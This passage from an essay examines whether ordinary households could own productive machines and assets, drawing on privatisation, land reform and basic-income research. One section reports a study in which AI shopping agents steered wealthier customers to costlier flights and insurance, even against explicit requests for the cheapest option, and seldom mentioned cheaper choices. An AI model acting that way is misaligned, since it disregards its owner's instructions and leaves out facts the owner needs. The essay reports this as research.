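The company pays about a quarter as much per hour of use, because the family's robot stands idle for 22 hours a day and becomes obsolete long before it wears out. *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026) gives the maker's figure for a NEO's battery life as about four hours, so to run one for sixteen hours a day, a company could keep charged batteries ready or let robots take turns.

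Large owners' advantage depends on how many hours each machine is used and hardly at all on how many machines they own. A family that needs help eight hours a day, perhaps to look after an elderly parent, would pay about $2.60 an hour with its own robot. Four neighbouring families who shared a robot, as in Chesterton's guilds, and each used it for two hours a day would pay the same rate.

Serving homes also costs a company more than running a warehouse. If its robots spent half their working time travelling between houses, each useful hour would cost $4.26, plus the vans. That is still less than half of what the family with two hours of work for its robot pays per hour, but the gap would close if the family found a few more hours of work for it.

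### Computers, combs and laundry

In the 1960s computers were so expensive that many people at a university or company shared one. Grosch's law, a rule of thumb, held that a machine costing twice as much did about four times the work, so one large computer was a better buy than several small ones. Cheap microprocessors ended that advantage in the 1970s and 1980s. A personal computer was slow and sat idle most of the day, but it was cheap enough that this didn't matter, and its owner didn't have to wait for a turn or ask permission to use it.

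Since the 2000s, fast internet connections have let companies move much of the storage and heavy computing back into data centres. People still own their phones and laptops, but a few companies own most of the machines these devices depend on. Goldfarb expects AI to spread as quickly as personal computers and the internet did, and notes that 40 percent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. Most of them were using it on a company's machines, however, so a technology can be widely used while very few people own the part that earns the money.

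Home robots could easily develop the same way, with the household owning the body and paying a company for most of the computing. Some of the computing would have to be done on board, because a robot that is about to drop a glass can't wait for an answer from a distant server.

Cheap home 3D printers, such as those descended from Bowyer's RepRap, have not replaced factories, partly because small factory-made goods such as combs cost almost nothing to post. The printers are useful for making things a factory has no reason to make, such as a replacement knob for a cooker discontinued years ago. The cooker's owner knows exactly what is needed, which is the kind of local knowledge Hayek had in mind.

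Most families in rich countries wash their clothes at home, even though a commercial laundry can wash each load more cheaply and a home machine is idle nearly all week. They do this because the machine is cheap, and sending clothes out and waiting for them is a nuisance.

Small owners' machines have a reasonable chance of competing when they do household work for their owners, such as laundry, cooking, cleaning and care, because somebody or something has to be in the house to do it. They have a poor chance when they make goods for sale, as with the 3D printer, because large firms can make the same goods and ship them anywhere.

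### Whose orders does the machine follow?

Sammartino's worry that makers could keep control of the robots they sell also applies to the AI that runs them. Sharp and colleagues point out that people who use a hosted model may have little say over updates and depend on the provider for access. They expect people with fewer alternatives to rely on agents more heavily, so an interruption in access would hurt them most.

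People who own a machine can still lose the use of it if it depends on its maker's servers. The American company Embodied sold families a $799 companion robot for children called Moxie, which needed the company's servers to hold a conversation. In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing and that the robots would soon stop working.

A robot can also serve its maker while working for its owner. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, warn that makers could train later models on what home robots record, without real consent. The robots could also repeat their makers' views to the families they work for. Perlo and colleagues expect the rich to buy fleets of robots while people without capital have to rent, which would leave renters even more exposed to such influence than owners.

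Running a robot's open-weight model on a computer at home would prevent a company from switching the robot off or changing it overnight, but would not guarantee that the robot followed instructions. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested 13 AI models as personal shopping agents in 325,000 experiments. Each agent chose flights, health insurance or doctoral programmes for an invented customer from a fixed list of 200 options. The requests were identical, but the agents could infer how rich the customer was by looking up personal details or reading the customer's email.

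Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier customers, although nobody had told them to consider wealth. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect: the flights it recommended to wealthier customers cost $198 more on average, and the insurance cost $284 a month more. The researchers ran three Qwen models on their own computers, and two of them behaved much like the hosted models. The larger of these two recommended flights to wealthy customers that cost $141 more. The smallest Qwen model showed almost no effect, mainly because it seldom looked up the financial details.

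A richer customer might well prefer a more comfortable seat, so a higher price alone doesn't prove that the agent served the customer badly. The results are more troubling when customers asked for the cheapest flight, because Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy customers and $128 to poor ones. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The agents rarely mentioned that a cheaper flight was available.

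Hiding the customer's financial details removed most of the difference, but hiding other details did not and sometimes increased it. GPT-5.5's insurance gap grew by 40 percent when it couldn't see the customer's job. The customers were invented and each exchange was a single request, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain. Poorer customers often got cheaper recommendations, so this fault would do little harm to the people a robot grant is meant to help. But it shows that an agent can disregard its owner's wishes even when no seller has paid for influence and the owner controls the hardware.

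Setting an exact price limit worked much better than asking for the cheapest option, and it brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models. But owners can't put a number on everything they want from a machine. Hadfield and Koh liken an AI agent's instructions to a contract, which can never cover every situation, so the agent has to fill in what is missing. A large company can afford to test its agents thoroughly and monitor them, while a household would usually have to trust the maker.

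## Do people keep productive assets they are given?

A robot or a block of shares benefits a household only while the household keeps it. If most people sold theirs in the first hard year, the machines would soon belong to a few owners again. Governments and charities have handed out companies, farms, houses, cattle and cash, and researchers have followed some of the recipients for decades.

### Vouchers for companies

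After communism fell, governments that owned nearly every factory wanted to privatise them quickly, but their citizens had little money to buy them. In August 1992 President Boris Yeltsin signed a decree that let every Russian buy a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles for 25 roubles. Officials valued the property at 1.4 trillion roubles and issued about 140 million vouchers, according to Gateway to Russia's *How privatization changed the Soviet economy 30 years ago*. Holders could exchange a voucher for shares in a company, put it into an investment fund, give it away or sell it.

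Some people sold their vouchers at once. In November 1992 a voucher fetched a little over 4,000 roubles on the exchanges, while a handwritten notice outside a Moscow bread shop offered 1,000. Clarke (1992), in *Yeltsin's 'people's capitalism' scheme aids mafia*, an article for a left-wing newspaper, saw that passers-by had torn off all the tags with the phone number. Selling for 1,000 roubles was a bad deal, but selling for 4,000 may have been sensible, because prices rose about 26-fold in Russia that year, many families needed money for food, and nobody knew what a share in a Soviet factory was worth. The low values that buyers put on the companies puzzled even Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), economists who had advised the government on the programme.

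At first ownership was widely spread. The Moscow Times' *The Voucher Is Merely a Beginning* reported that after 20 months Russia had more shareholders than the United States. About 500 funds had collected 23.2 percent of the vouchers, and the five largest held about 27 percent of those, according to galbithink's *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation*. But the funds' stake in the companies was about a quarter of their share of the vouchers, because the state and the companies' managers and workers kept most of the shares. Supyan writes that Russians received equal vouchers but no working way to use them, which led to abuses and mass disappointment.

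A decade later, a few very rich businessmen, the oligarchs, controlled a substantial part of the economy (Guriev and Rachinsky 2005, *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism*). The oligarchs had not bought all of it from ordinary Russians. In 1995, after the voucher programme had ended, the government pledged stakes in oil and metals companies as security for bank loans, and the banks' owners ended up with the stakes. Guriev and Rachinsky also found that the oligarchs seemed to run their firms more efficiently than other Russian owners, which supports the argument that large owners get more out of capital.

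In Czechoslovakia each adult could pay about $30 for vouchers worth 1,000 points and bid the points for shares. The vouchers carried the holder's name, which made them harder to sell on the street. About 8 million of the 10.4 million Czechs took part, and most gave their vouchers to investment funds. By 1996 about 15 funds owned two-thirds of the shares on the Prague exchange, according to IR Impact's *Governance Czech-Up* (1996). Kočenda and Valachy (2002), in *Firm Ownership Structures*, found that ownership of the privatised firms became still more concentrated between 1996 and 1999 for every type of owner they studied except banks.

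Few Czechs could judge what a steelworks was worth, so it was reasonable to use a fund. But the fund managers had little reason to look after the companies. Suppose a fund owns a fifth of a company and pays its manager 2 percent of the fund's value each year. If the manager raises the company's value by $10 million, the fund gains $2 million and the yearly fee rises by $40,000. If the company instead sells a $10 million plant for $5 million to a firm the manager secretly owns, the manager gains $5 million. Czechs called this "tunnelling", and weak protection for small shareholders made it easy to get away with.

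*Investment Funds in Mass Privatization* (1997), a World Bank paper, concluded that funds in Russia and the Czech Republic had either failed to raise the value of their holdings or withheld the gains from their investors. Dividends were extremely low. The World Bank later wrote that its faith in vouchers "was misplaced" or at least overemphasised. It thought countries had done better when they set up rules and supervision, let in foreign investors and encouraged competition as ownership changed.

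Weak laws therefore explain more of the disappointment than people's poor judgement does. Small investors received very little both in Russia, where they could easily sell their vouchers, and in the Czech Republic, where they couldn't. A grant of shares in a country with honest courts would avoid much of this, especially if the shares were in funds that track the market, as they are in Trump Accounts.

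### A farm from a lottery drum

Georgia gave away land by lottery in 1832, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the gift from the character of the people who received it. The land was the home of the Cherokee, whom the state drove out by force in 1838 on the Trail of Tears. Only white settlers could enter the lottery.

*Up from Poverty?* (Bleakley and Ferrie, 2012) describes Georgia's 1832 Cherokee Land Lottery. Nearly every white man who had lived in Georgia for three years registered, for a fee of 12.5 cents. Officials drew a name from one drum and a slip from another, and the slip was either blank or gave the number of a plot, usually of 160 acres. Close to 15,000 men won, about one in five. A winner paid $18 to claim the land and could sell it the same day without ever seeing it.

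Bleakley and Ferrie then looked for more than 14,000 eligible men in the 1850 census, which recorded their land and slaves. Winners were on average about $700 richer than losers, a difference equal to roughly 900 days of an unskilled labourer's pay. The average plot was worth between $464 and $716 in 1850, depending on how much of it the owner had improved. On average, the winners had kept the value of their prize for 18 years, as land or in some other form.

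But the poorest third of winners were as poor as the poorest third of losers. Winners in the middle of the distribution were about $200 richer than losers at the same point, and those in the upper part were more than $500 richer. If every winner had kept his plot or its value, hardly any would have been left with nothing.

This was a large gift. Scaled up by the growth in unskilled wages, $700 was equivalent to about $142,000 in 2010. That is more than half of the $240,000 in shares that each American adult would need in order to receive $1,000 a month at a 5 percent payout.

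Bleakley and Ferrie suggest that some winners spent the money early, lacked the skill to run a farm or took reckless risks, but they cannot tell which mattered most. The census may also have missed some of the winners' wealth, since it left out tools, cattle, savings and any property worth less than $100. A man who used his prize to pay off debts would also appear to have nothing. But few people in rural Georgia held much wealth other than land and slaves, so these omissions probably explain only part of the result.

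The gains did not reach the next generation either. Bleakley and Ferrie (2013), in *Shocking Behavior*, found that winners had slightly more children but were no more likely to send them to school. Their sons were no richer in 1870 than the sons of losers, and their grandchildren were no more likely to read or go to school. The sons' wealth is weak evidence about the winners' prudence, because the Civil War freed the slaves who made up part of the winners' extra wealth and ruined many Southern landowners. The children's schooling is better evidence, because the fathers decided on it before the war, when they already had the money.

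### Council houses

Britain's Housing Act of 1980 gave council tenants, who rented cheaply from local government, the right to buy their homes. Councils in England have sold 1.9 million homes this way, at an average discount of 44 percent (Williams 2025, *How did Right to Buy change the UK housing market?*). The Chartered Institute of Housing (2026) counts 2.8 million sales across the United Kingdom by March 2025, which brought in £62 billion.

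Private landlords now let about two in five council homes sold under Right to Buy. New Economics Foundation's *More than 4 in 10 council homes sold under right to buy* (2024) put the figure at 41 percent, up 3.2 percentage points since 2014/15. The latest figure, in Scottish Housing News' *Loss of 2.8 million social homes through Right to Buy*, is still around 40 percent. That is below an earlier forecast by *Inside Housing* magazine, reported in the Independent, that landlords would have more than half by 2026.

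These numbers describe what happened to the houses, not to the buyers, who may have done well. Someone who bought a £100,000 home for £56,000 and later sold it at the market price kept the discount and any rise in value. Many early buyers have died or moved since the 1980s. Most of the homes have not passed to landlords after up to 45 years, which suggests that buyers did not rush to sell. But the buyers were tenants who wanted to own a home and could get a loan, so they were probably more careful with money than the average person. They also had to repay part of the discount if they sold within the first few years.

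The sales did much less for people who came later. The share of households in social housing, which councils and housing associations let at low rents, fell from 31 percent in 1981 to 17 percent. When The Independent reported the forecast, the average private rent in England was £210 a week and the average social rent was £88. A young family may now pay a landlord the higher rent for a house that its grandparents' neighbours bought at a discount. As in the imaginary village, a one-off transfer helped the people who were there at the time. If the councils had kept the houses, as a public fund would keep its shares, they could have let them at low rents to each new generation.

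### Land for tenant farmers

South Korea's land reform of 1950 lasted better. The law limited a farm to about three hectares. The government bought land above that limit from landlords and sold it to the tenants for one and a half times a year's harvest, payable over five years. The new owners could not sell, mortgage or rent out the land until they had paid for it.

According to *Land Reform, Agricultural Productivity, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Kim and Lee, 2025), the reform effectively ended tenant farming, and farm productivity and school enrolment rose more where more farmers had been tenants. In *Land Reform in Korea 1950*, Shin calculates that the government redistributed only about 70 percent of the land it had aimed for, mainly because of loopholes in the law. He adds that the Korean War disrupted the schedule, but agrees that the reform abolished the old system of absentee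 landlords.

Taiwan's land reform shows that spreading ownership doesn't always raise output. Kim and Wang (2024), in *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961*, found that rice yields rose where the government handed out public land formerly owned by the Japanese. Breaking up large private estates reduced tenancy but did not raise productivity, perhaps because some of the new farms were too small to be profitable. Women left those farms for factory jobs. The gains from the public land explain at most a modest part of Taiwan's growth in yields.

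Korean tenants had two advantages over Georgia's lottery winners. They already knew how to farm the land they received, and the limit on farm size restricted buyers as well as sellers. Even after the five years, a family in debt could legally sell only to someone still under the limit, so no landlord could buy up the village's land.

### Cows, cash and Kenyan villages

Charities and economists have since run experiments that give assets to very poor families. In 2015, Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and others published a trial in *Science* that covered Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. Each household received an asset, usually livestock, along with training, regular visits from a coach, some money for food and help with saving. A year after the programme ended, these families still owned and consumed more than similar families outside it.

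Clare Balboni and colleagues followed 6,000 very poor households in Bangladesh for eleven years. The charity BRAC gave many of them livestock, usually a cow, and asked them to keep it for two years. Families whose total assets then exceeded a certain level kept accumulating more and moved into better work, while those still below it slid back despite receiving the same gift. A cow earns more for someone who already has a shed and a cart. A household robot may also earn little for a family with no land, tools or savings for repairs.

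Bleakley and Ferrie looked for such a threshold in Georgia and found no sign of one, even though the prize should have lifted a landless labourer well above it. Unlike the lottery, the Bangladeshi programme included two years of training and visits. Perhaps poor people need both a large enough gift and help in using it.

Small business grants in Uganda had more mixed results. In 2008 the government gave groups of young people about $400 a person to start skilled trades. According to *The Long Term Impacts of Grants on Poverty*, recipients earned 38 percent more than non-recipients after four years. Non-recipients had caught up after nine years, but recipients still owned more assets. Cash transfers also raised both total and financial assets in an analysis that pooled 115 studies of 72 programmes in low- and middle-income countries. Knight (2026) reproduces the summary of that analysis in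 *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis of Unconditional cash*.

The most useful trial for choosing between shares and a basic income took place in 295 Kenyan villages, where the charity GiveDirectly began sending payments by mobile phone in 2018. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) compared villages where every adult received a single payment with villages where every adult received 75 cents a day, paid monthly.

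| Payment to each adult | Villages | Total promised |
|---|---|---|
| Single payment | 71 | about $500 |
| Monthly for 2 years | 80 | about $550 |
| Monthly for 12 years | 44 | about $3,300 |
| None | 100 | $0 |

Banerjee and colleagues surveyed the villages after almost two years, when all three groups had received about the same amount. The twelve-year villages had 25 percent more businesses outside farming than villages without payments, and the profits of those businesses had nearly doubled. The single payment did at least as well. The two-year payments had noticeably smaller effects.

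Banerjee and colleagues explain this with the cost of starting a business. A shop needs stock and shelves before it earns anything. People who received a single payment could buy these at once. People promised twelve years of income could save up, knowing that later payments would help the business grow. By the time people on the two-year scheme had saved enough, their payments were about to stop.

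Many people in the twelve-year villages used savings clubs to turn their monthly money into larger sums. If ten people each put in $10 a month, a different person takes home $100 each month until everyone has had a turn. Yearly payments into these clubs rose by an amount equal to about a fifth of the money people received each year. Over the whole trial, families in the three groups received about $3,000 (after adjusting for Kenya's lower prices). They built up possessions, livestock, business assets and savings worth between $580 and $1,150, or about a fifth to two-fifths of what they received, not counting land.

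The difference between the single payment and the twelve-year payments was not statistically significant. But in OPB's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023), Andrew Zeitlin, an economist not involved in the research, calls the result impressive because the twelve-year promise was worth much more. The single payment did less to relieve depression, perhaps because its recipients had taken a risk on a business and had nothing to fall back on.

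*Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) reported that recipients lost the extra income from their new businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic, but were still less hungry, ill and depressed than people in the other villages.

Longer-term evidence comes from another GiveDirectly programme in Kenya, which gave poor households about $1,000 once. *Long-Run Enterprise Responses to Redistribution* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2023) measured the effects five to seven years later. Profits from businesses outside farming were about 18 percent higher in areas that had received more cash, but the figures are preliminary and the difference could be due to chance. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) reports that recipients spent about 12 percent more than similar households up to seven years later.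 The charity has an interest in finding lasting benefits, and it expects ten-year results within a year. Its report also describes a follow-up in Uganda twelve years after the grants, during the pandemic, when men who had received them were earning 22 percent more than other men.

These results are encouraging about people's habits. They are weaker evidence about an automated economy, because a Kenyan family earns money from its shop by working in it. If machines ran every shop more cheaply, a family that saved its payments would have to buy shares or robots and accept whatever return those assets earned.

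### Forbidding sale

The Georgia lottery is the strongest evidence for a ban on selling. If a grant of shares left the poorest third with nothing after 18 years, and nobody could earn wages any more, those people could never rebuild their savings. A ban would also protect people from relatives, creditors and salesmen who press them to sell.

A ban on selling shares would not have protected the Czechs, because tunnelling emptied the companies while people still held their shares. Such a ban works only alongside laws that stop managers from stripping companies of their assets.

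From 1887 the US government broke up many Native American reservations into family plots and held each plot in trust, usually for 25 years, so that the owner could not sell it. Officials later ended many of these trusts early. The owners then had to pay property tax and deal with buyers who knew far more about land prices. By 1934 about two-thirds of the land allotted to individuals had been sold.

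A 1971 settlement gave each of about 80,000 Alaska Native people 100 shares in a regional company that held land and money, and banned selling the shares for 20 years. Before the ban ran out, Congress extended it indefinitely but let each company's shareholders vote to end it. Shareholders have almost always kept it. Children born after 1971 received no shares unless they inherited some or shareholders voted to issue more.

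A permanent ban on selling shares takes away much of what it means to own them. The owner can't sell to pay for an operation, move abroad or start a business. She also can't leave a company she thinks is badly run, unless the rules let her swap its shares for those of another company, as Roemer's coupons would. Kenyans who had a choice in an earlier GiveDirectly programme overwhelmingly preferred one large payment to a series of small ones of the same value, so people evidently put a high value on having the money at once. Shares that can't be sold are close to a basic income, except that the payment comes from a company and the owner may have a vote.

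A ban on selling the shares doesn't stop people from selling the income. Suppose someone holds $240,000 in shares that she can't sell and receives $12,000 a year in dividends. A lender could offer her cash now for the next ten years of dividends. She would get about $74,000 at 10 percent interest, or about $37,000 at 30 percent, and in either case she would receive no dividends for ten years.

The law could refuse to enforce such deals, just as American law already prevents people from signing over their Social Security pensions to a lender. Some lenders would still lend to anyone with a guaranteed income, but they would lend less if they had no right to seize it. In the Kenyan trial, people who expected twelve years of payments did not borrow more, but credit is scarce in those villages and Americans would find it much easier to borrow.

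A milder rule, modelled on Korea's limit on farm size, would let people sell but cap how much anyone could own. A family could sell its shares in an emergency, but only to another fairly small owner. However, rich people would try to hold shares through relatives and companies, which could weaken the cap much as loopholes weakened the Korean reform. The cap would also lower the price sellers could get, because it would exclude the richest buyers.

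A government could also give the shares in yearly instalments. Someone who receives $240,000 of shares at 18 and sells them all has lost the whole grant. If she instead received $6,000 of shares every year for forty years, she could sell everything at 25 and start again the next year. But people would have to wait for a worthwhile income. By 30 she would have received only $72,000 of shares, which would pay about $300 a month.

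## What people do with income they did not work for

Dividends, a basic income and income from renting out a robot would all let people live without a job. Many people fear that recipients would become idle or lose their sense of purpose, while others hope they would flourish. Two essays from the Great Depression set out these expectations.

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in rich countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century, and that people might then work fifteen hours a week. He expected them to find this hard at first, because they had been taught to strive rather than to enjoy themselves. He thought the rich, who already had free time, had mostly failed to use it well. He wanted to share the remaining work among everyone in short shifts. Living standards have risen about as much as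 he predicted, but a full-time job still takes more than double the fifteen hours he suggested.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a four-hour working day in his essay *In Praise of Idleness* (1932). He argued that people chose passive amusements because work left them too tired for anything else. With more free time and a better education, he expected many to take up painting, science or writing, and thought at least 1 percent would probably do something of public importance. But he conceded that a man who had worked long hours all his life would be bored if he suddenly had nothing to do.

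If people work less because of a basic income, that matters only while the economy still needs workers, because taxes on their wages then fund much of the basic income. Under full automation, everyone could stop working without reducing output, and the question would be whether they lived well.

### Monthly payments in three countries

Three recent trials in rich countries paid randomly chosen people every month, so differences between them and the comparison group should be due to the payments.

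| | United States | Germany | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 1,000 people on low incomes, aged 21–40 | 107 people living alone and not unemployed, aged 21–40 | 2,000 unemployed people, aged 25–58 |
| Payment | $1,000 a month | €1,200 a month | €560 a month, replacing unemployment benefit |
| Length | 3 years from November 2020 | 3 years from June 2021 | 2 years, 2017–2018 |
| Comparison group | 2,000 people paid $50 a month | 1,580 people | About 173,000 people |

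OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped fund, studied the American payments, which raised the average household's income by about 40 percent. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients were 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group and worked about 1.4 hours a week less. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For every dollar a household received, it earned about 29 cents less.

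Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They did not spend noticeably more time looking after children, exercising or improving their skills. Their spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer on average, but their jobs were no better, contrary to some supporters' expectation that a basic income would let people hold out for better ones. They showed more interest in starting a business, but were not significantly more likely to start one.

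Recipients were happier in the first year, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the second. Companion papers reported a similar pattern for stress and mental health, no improvement in physical health even in blood tests, and no clear effect on net worth, because debts rose along with savings. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents spent more on their children and supervised them more closely. They also reported more stress and developmental difficulties in their children, possibly because they were watching more carefully.

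The trial gives little support to either expectation. Most recipients who had jobs kept them, and few changed their lives. The payments also made recipients value work more and think worse of people who don't work, according to another companion paper.

In Germany, *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no change in the share of people with jobs. But with only 107 recipients, the study could rule out only changes larger than about 5 points, so its data are consistent with the 3.9-point fall in the American trial. Recipients reported working 1.3 hours a week less, almost the same reduction as among the Americans. About 3 percent switched to part-time work, and a similar number took up training or education.

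*Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found significant improvements in German recipients' mental health and life satisfaction. It also reported that they gave nearly 8 percent of the money to charity, relatives or friends. The recipients were single and already had work, income or studies to fill their days, so these gains in well-being are weak evidence of how people with nothing to do would fare.

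The Finnish experiment mainly tested a change in the rules. Recipients who stayed unemployed received about as much as before, but they no longer had to look for work and could keep the payment if they found a job. *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*, by Salokangas, Sirniö and colleagues, reports no significant effect on employment in the first year. In the second, recipients worked 6.6 days more than the comparison group. But the government also tightened the rules for unemployment benefit that year, which affected the comparison group, so the gain is hard to interpret.

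Recipients in Finland's basic income experiment used 8 to 11 percent fewer psychiatric medicines, according to *Health effects of cash transfers* (Hämäläinen, Simanainen and Verho, 2025). Hämäläinen and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to money, since the experiment raised average incomes by 9 to 11 percent. Freedom from job centres is a less likely cause, because most recipients kept claiming unemployment benefits and accepted the obligations that came with them. Most of the effects faded once the payments ended.

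Many smaller American pilots have reported better employment results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) counts 122 of them between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomised pilots that published employment results, recipients were on average 0.8 percentage points more likely to have a job. Only four of the 30 paid 500 people or more, so many of the individual results could easily be due to chance.

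### Money that lasts

A person whose payments stop in three years has good reason to keep her job. Alaska's dividend and large lottery prizes come closer to a permanent income.

Since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from its oil fund, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compares Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that resembled it before the dividend began, because nearly all Alaskans receive the payment. Alaskans were just as likely to have jobs as people in the comparison group, but the share of the population working part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher in Alaska.

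Jones and Marinescu think two effects may have cancelled out. Judging from lottery studies, the extra income alone should have lowered employment by about 1.7 percentage points. But Alaskans spend much of the dividend locally, which leads shops and restaurants to hire and should have raised employment by about 1 point. This explanation fits their results by industry, where employment seemed to fall in industries that sell outside the state and hardly changed in local services. Under full automation this offset would disappear, because shops would add robots instead of hiring people.

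Lottery prizes can be much larger. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues studied about 200,000 Swedish lottery players in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, comparing people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. Winning reduced annual earnings by about 1.1 percent of the prize for more than a decade. Most of this fall came from working fewer hours, and winners were no more likely to change employer or occupation. Winners' spouses also cut back, though by less.

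American lottery winners cut their earnings more than Swedish winners do. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, used tax records for 90,731 people who won at least $30,000. Households cut their yearly earnings by about 2.3 percent of the prize. For a $140,000 prize, that is about $3,200 a year, compared with about $1,900 for a Swedish couple.

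Golosov and colleagues also converted prizes into a yearly income. For each extra dollar of it, American households earned 50 cents less, paid 10 cents less tax on their earnings and spent 60 cents more. At that rate, people receiving a basic income of $12,000 a year would earn $6,000 less. In the OpenResearch trial, recipients earned only $1,800 less.

### Why the effects on work differ

The results of the lottery studies and the trials differ partly because researchers count the money differently. Lottery researchers usually assume that winners spread a prize over the rest of their lives, so a 30-year-old who wins $36,000 would use only about $3,600 of it in the first three years. The OpenResearch participants received a similar sum in monthly payments over three years and used at least 85 percent of it in that time, either by spending more or by earning less. They might have cut their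 work much less if they had treated the payments as a prize to save. Vivalt and colleagues find that the two kinds of study agree fairly well once they allow for this difference.

Richer recipients also seem to cut back more. American lottery winners in the poorest quarter cut their earnings by 1.3 percent of the prize, and those in the richest quarter by 3.1 percent. People above the poverty line also seemed to cut back more than people below it in the OpenResearch trial. If a government moved $1,000 from a rich household to a poor one, the change in wealth alone would therefore lead the rich household to increase its work by more than the poor one reduced it. But the tax needed to raise the money would also discourage work by reducing the reward for each extra hour.

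Working conditions also differ between countries. At the start of the American trial, 44 percent of participants with jobs said they would prefer different hours. Workers in many low-paid jobs can't change their hours, and most of the fall in work came from people leaving their main job or staying out of work. German law gives many employees the right to shorter hours, so a German who wanted more free time could take it without resigning. Golosov and colleagues warn against using estimates from one country to predict results in another.

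None of these studies found large numbers of people giving up work. They do suggest that a permanent payment large enough to live on would reduce work more than the three-year trials did. A country that still relied on wages to fund the payment would be prudent to plan with the American lottery estimate.

### What a job gives besides pay

The best-known evidence about losing work comes from Marienthal, a village near Vienna whose textile factory closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published their study of the village in 1933. About three-quarters of the families had nobody in work. People borrowed only about half as many library books as before, even though they had more time to read and the library had stopped charging. When the researchers timed people walking down the main street, the men stopped again and again, while the women walked faster because they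 still had homes to run. Many men could barely account for how they had spent the day.

This is close to what Keynes dreaded, but the villagers were very poor. Their relief payments were far below their old wages, and taking odd jobs could end them. Families the researchers classed as "unbroken" had about 34 schillings a month per adult, while apathetic families had about 19. So some of their apparent loss of purpose was probably hunger and worry, which a good basic income would prevent.

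Jahoda later argued that, besides pay, a job gives people a timetable, contact with others outside the family, shared goals, social standing and regular activity. Later research supports her view. The economists Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann (1998) followed German workers over several years and found that losing a job lowered their life satisfaction by far more than the lost income could explain.

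Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) ran a more direct test in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh, where people had hardly any legal way to earn money. They gave some refugees paid work and others the same amount of money without work. The work improved psychological well-being much more than the cash alone, and two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. A camp offers few other things to do, so the benefit of a job would probably be smaller for someone with a garden, a football team and friends nearby.

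Marienthal became a test site again in 2020, when Austria's employment service offered a guaranteed job to the long-term unemployed there. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants gained income and security, as well as social standing, daily structure, company and a sense of shared purpose. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) reviews this programme alongside the German cash trial. Together they suggest that unemployed people benefit from a job and employed people from cash. It is less clear that a guaranteed job would still give people a shared purpose if they knew a machine could do the work better.

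### Leisure that other people respect

Retired people also live without working, and few of them are ashamed of it. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) used this to separate the effect of not working from the stigma of unemployment. They found that long-term unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired, though their days and incomes changed little. The satisfaction of people who retired from a job hardly changed. This suggests that much of the harm of unemployment comes from failing to do what others expect of you.

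Some of the harm of unemployment may come from being expected to work, and that part would disappear if nobody expected it. The economist Andrew Clark (2003) found that unemployed people in Britain were less unhappy in regions where more people were out of work. In Marienthal, though, nearly everybody was out of work and the men still lost heart. They were poorer than Clark's subjects, and the rest of Austria still expected them to work.

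The way retired people spend their time is only partly reassuring. Many volunteer or look after grandchildren, but older Americans also watch television for about four hours a day. That is less than Russell hoped for, but not the breakdown Keynes feared. Retired people have also had decades to make friends and find interests, often through their jobs, and most believe they have earned their leisure. A person who never had a job might find it harder to fill their free time.

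Lottery winners seem to cope well with money they did not earn. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed 3,362 Swedish players 5 to 22 years after they had won or missed a large prize. Larger prizes made people modestly more satisfied with their lives, by 0.037 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another) for every $100,000, and the effect showed no sign of fading. Any effect on happiness or mental health was too small to detect. The survey is evidence that unearned money does no harm, but it is weaker evidence that people are content without a job, because most winners kept working.

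### What no trial can show

No cash trial has paid a whole country enough to live on for a lifetime, and every trial took place in a society that depended on people's work. The payments in rich countries were too small or ended too soon for most people to give up their jobs for good. Even in the Kenyan village trial, where some adults will receive money for twelve years, recipients could use it to start businesses that needed their labour.

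Basic income trials could understate or overstate how well people would live without work. Free time is worth more when other people have it too. The sociologists Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim (2014) found that unemployed Americans' moods improved at weekends almost as much as workers' did, probably because their friends and families were free. A trial that frees one person while everyone she knows is at work would miss this benefit. But the trials also took place where jobs still supplied most people's friends, skills and daily routines. If jobs disappeared, clubs, schools and families would have to provide these, and nobody knows how well that would work.

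The trials were also too short to show how people would grow up without expecting to work. A teenager who saw no prospect of a job might stop studying or study only what interested her. Russell thought education would have to prepare people for leisure, and no experiment has tried that with a generation of children.

### A state payment or your own machine

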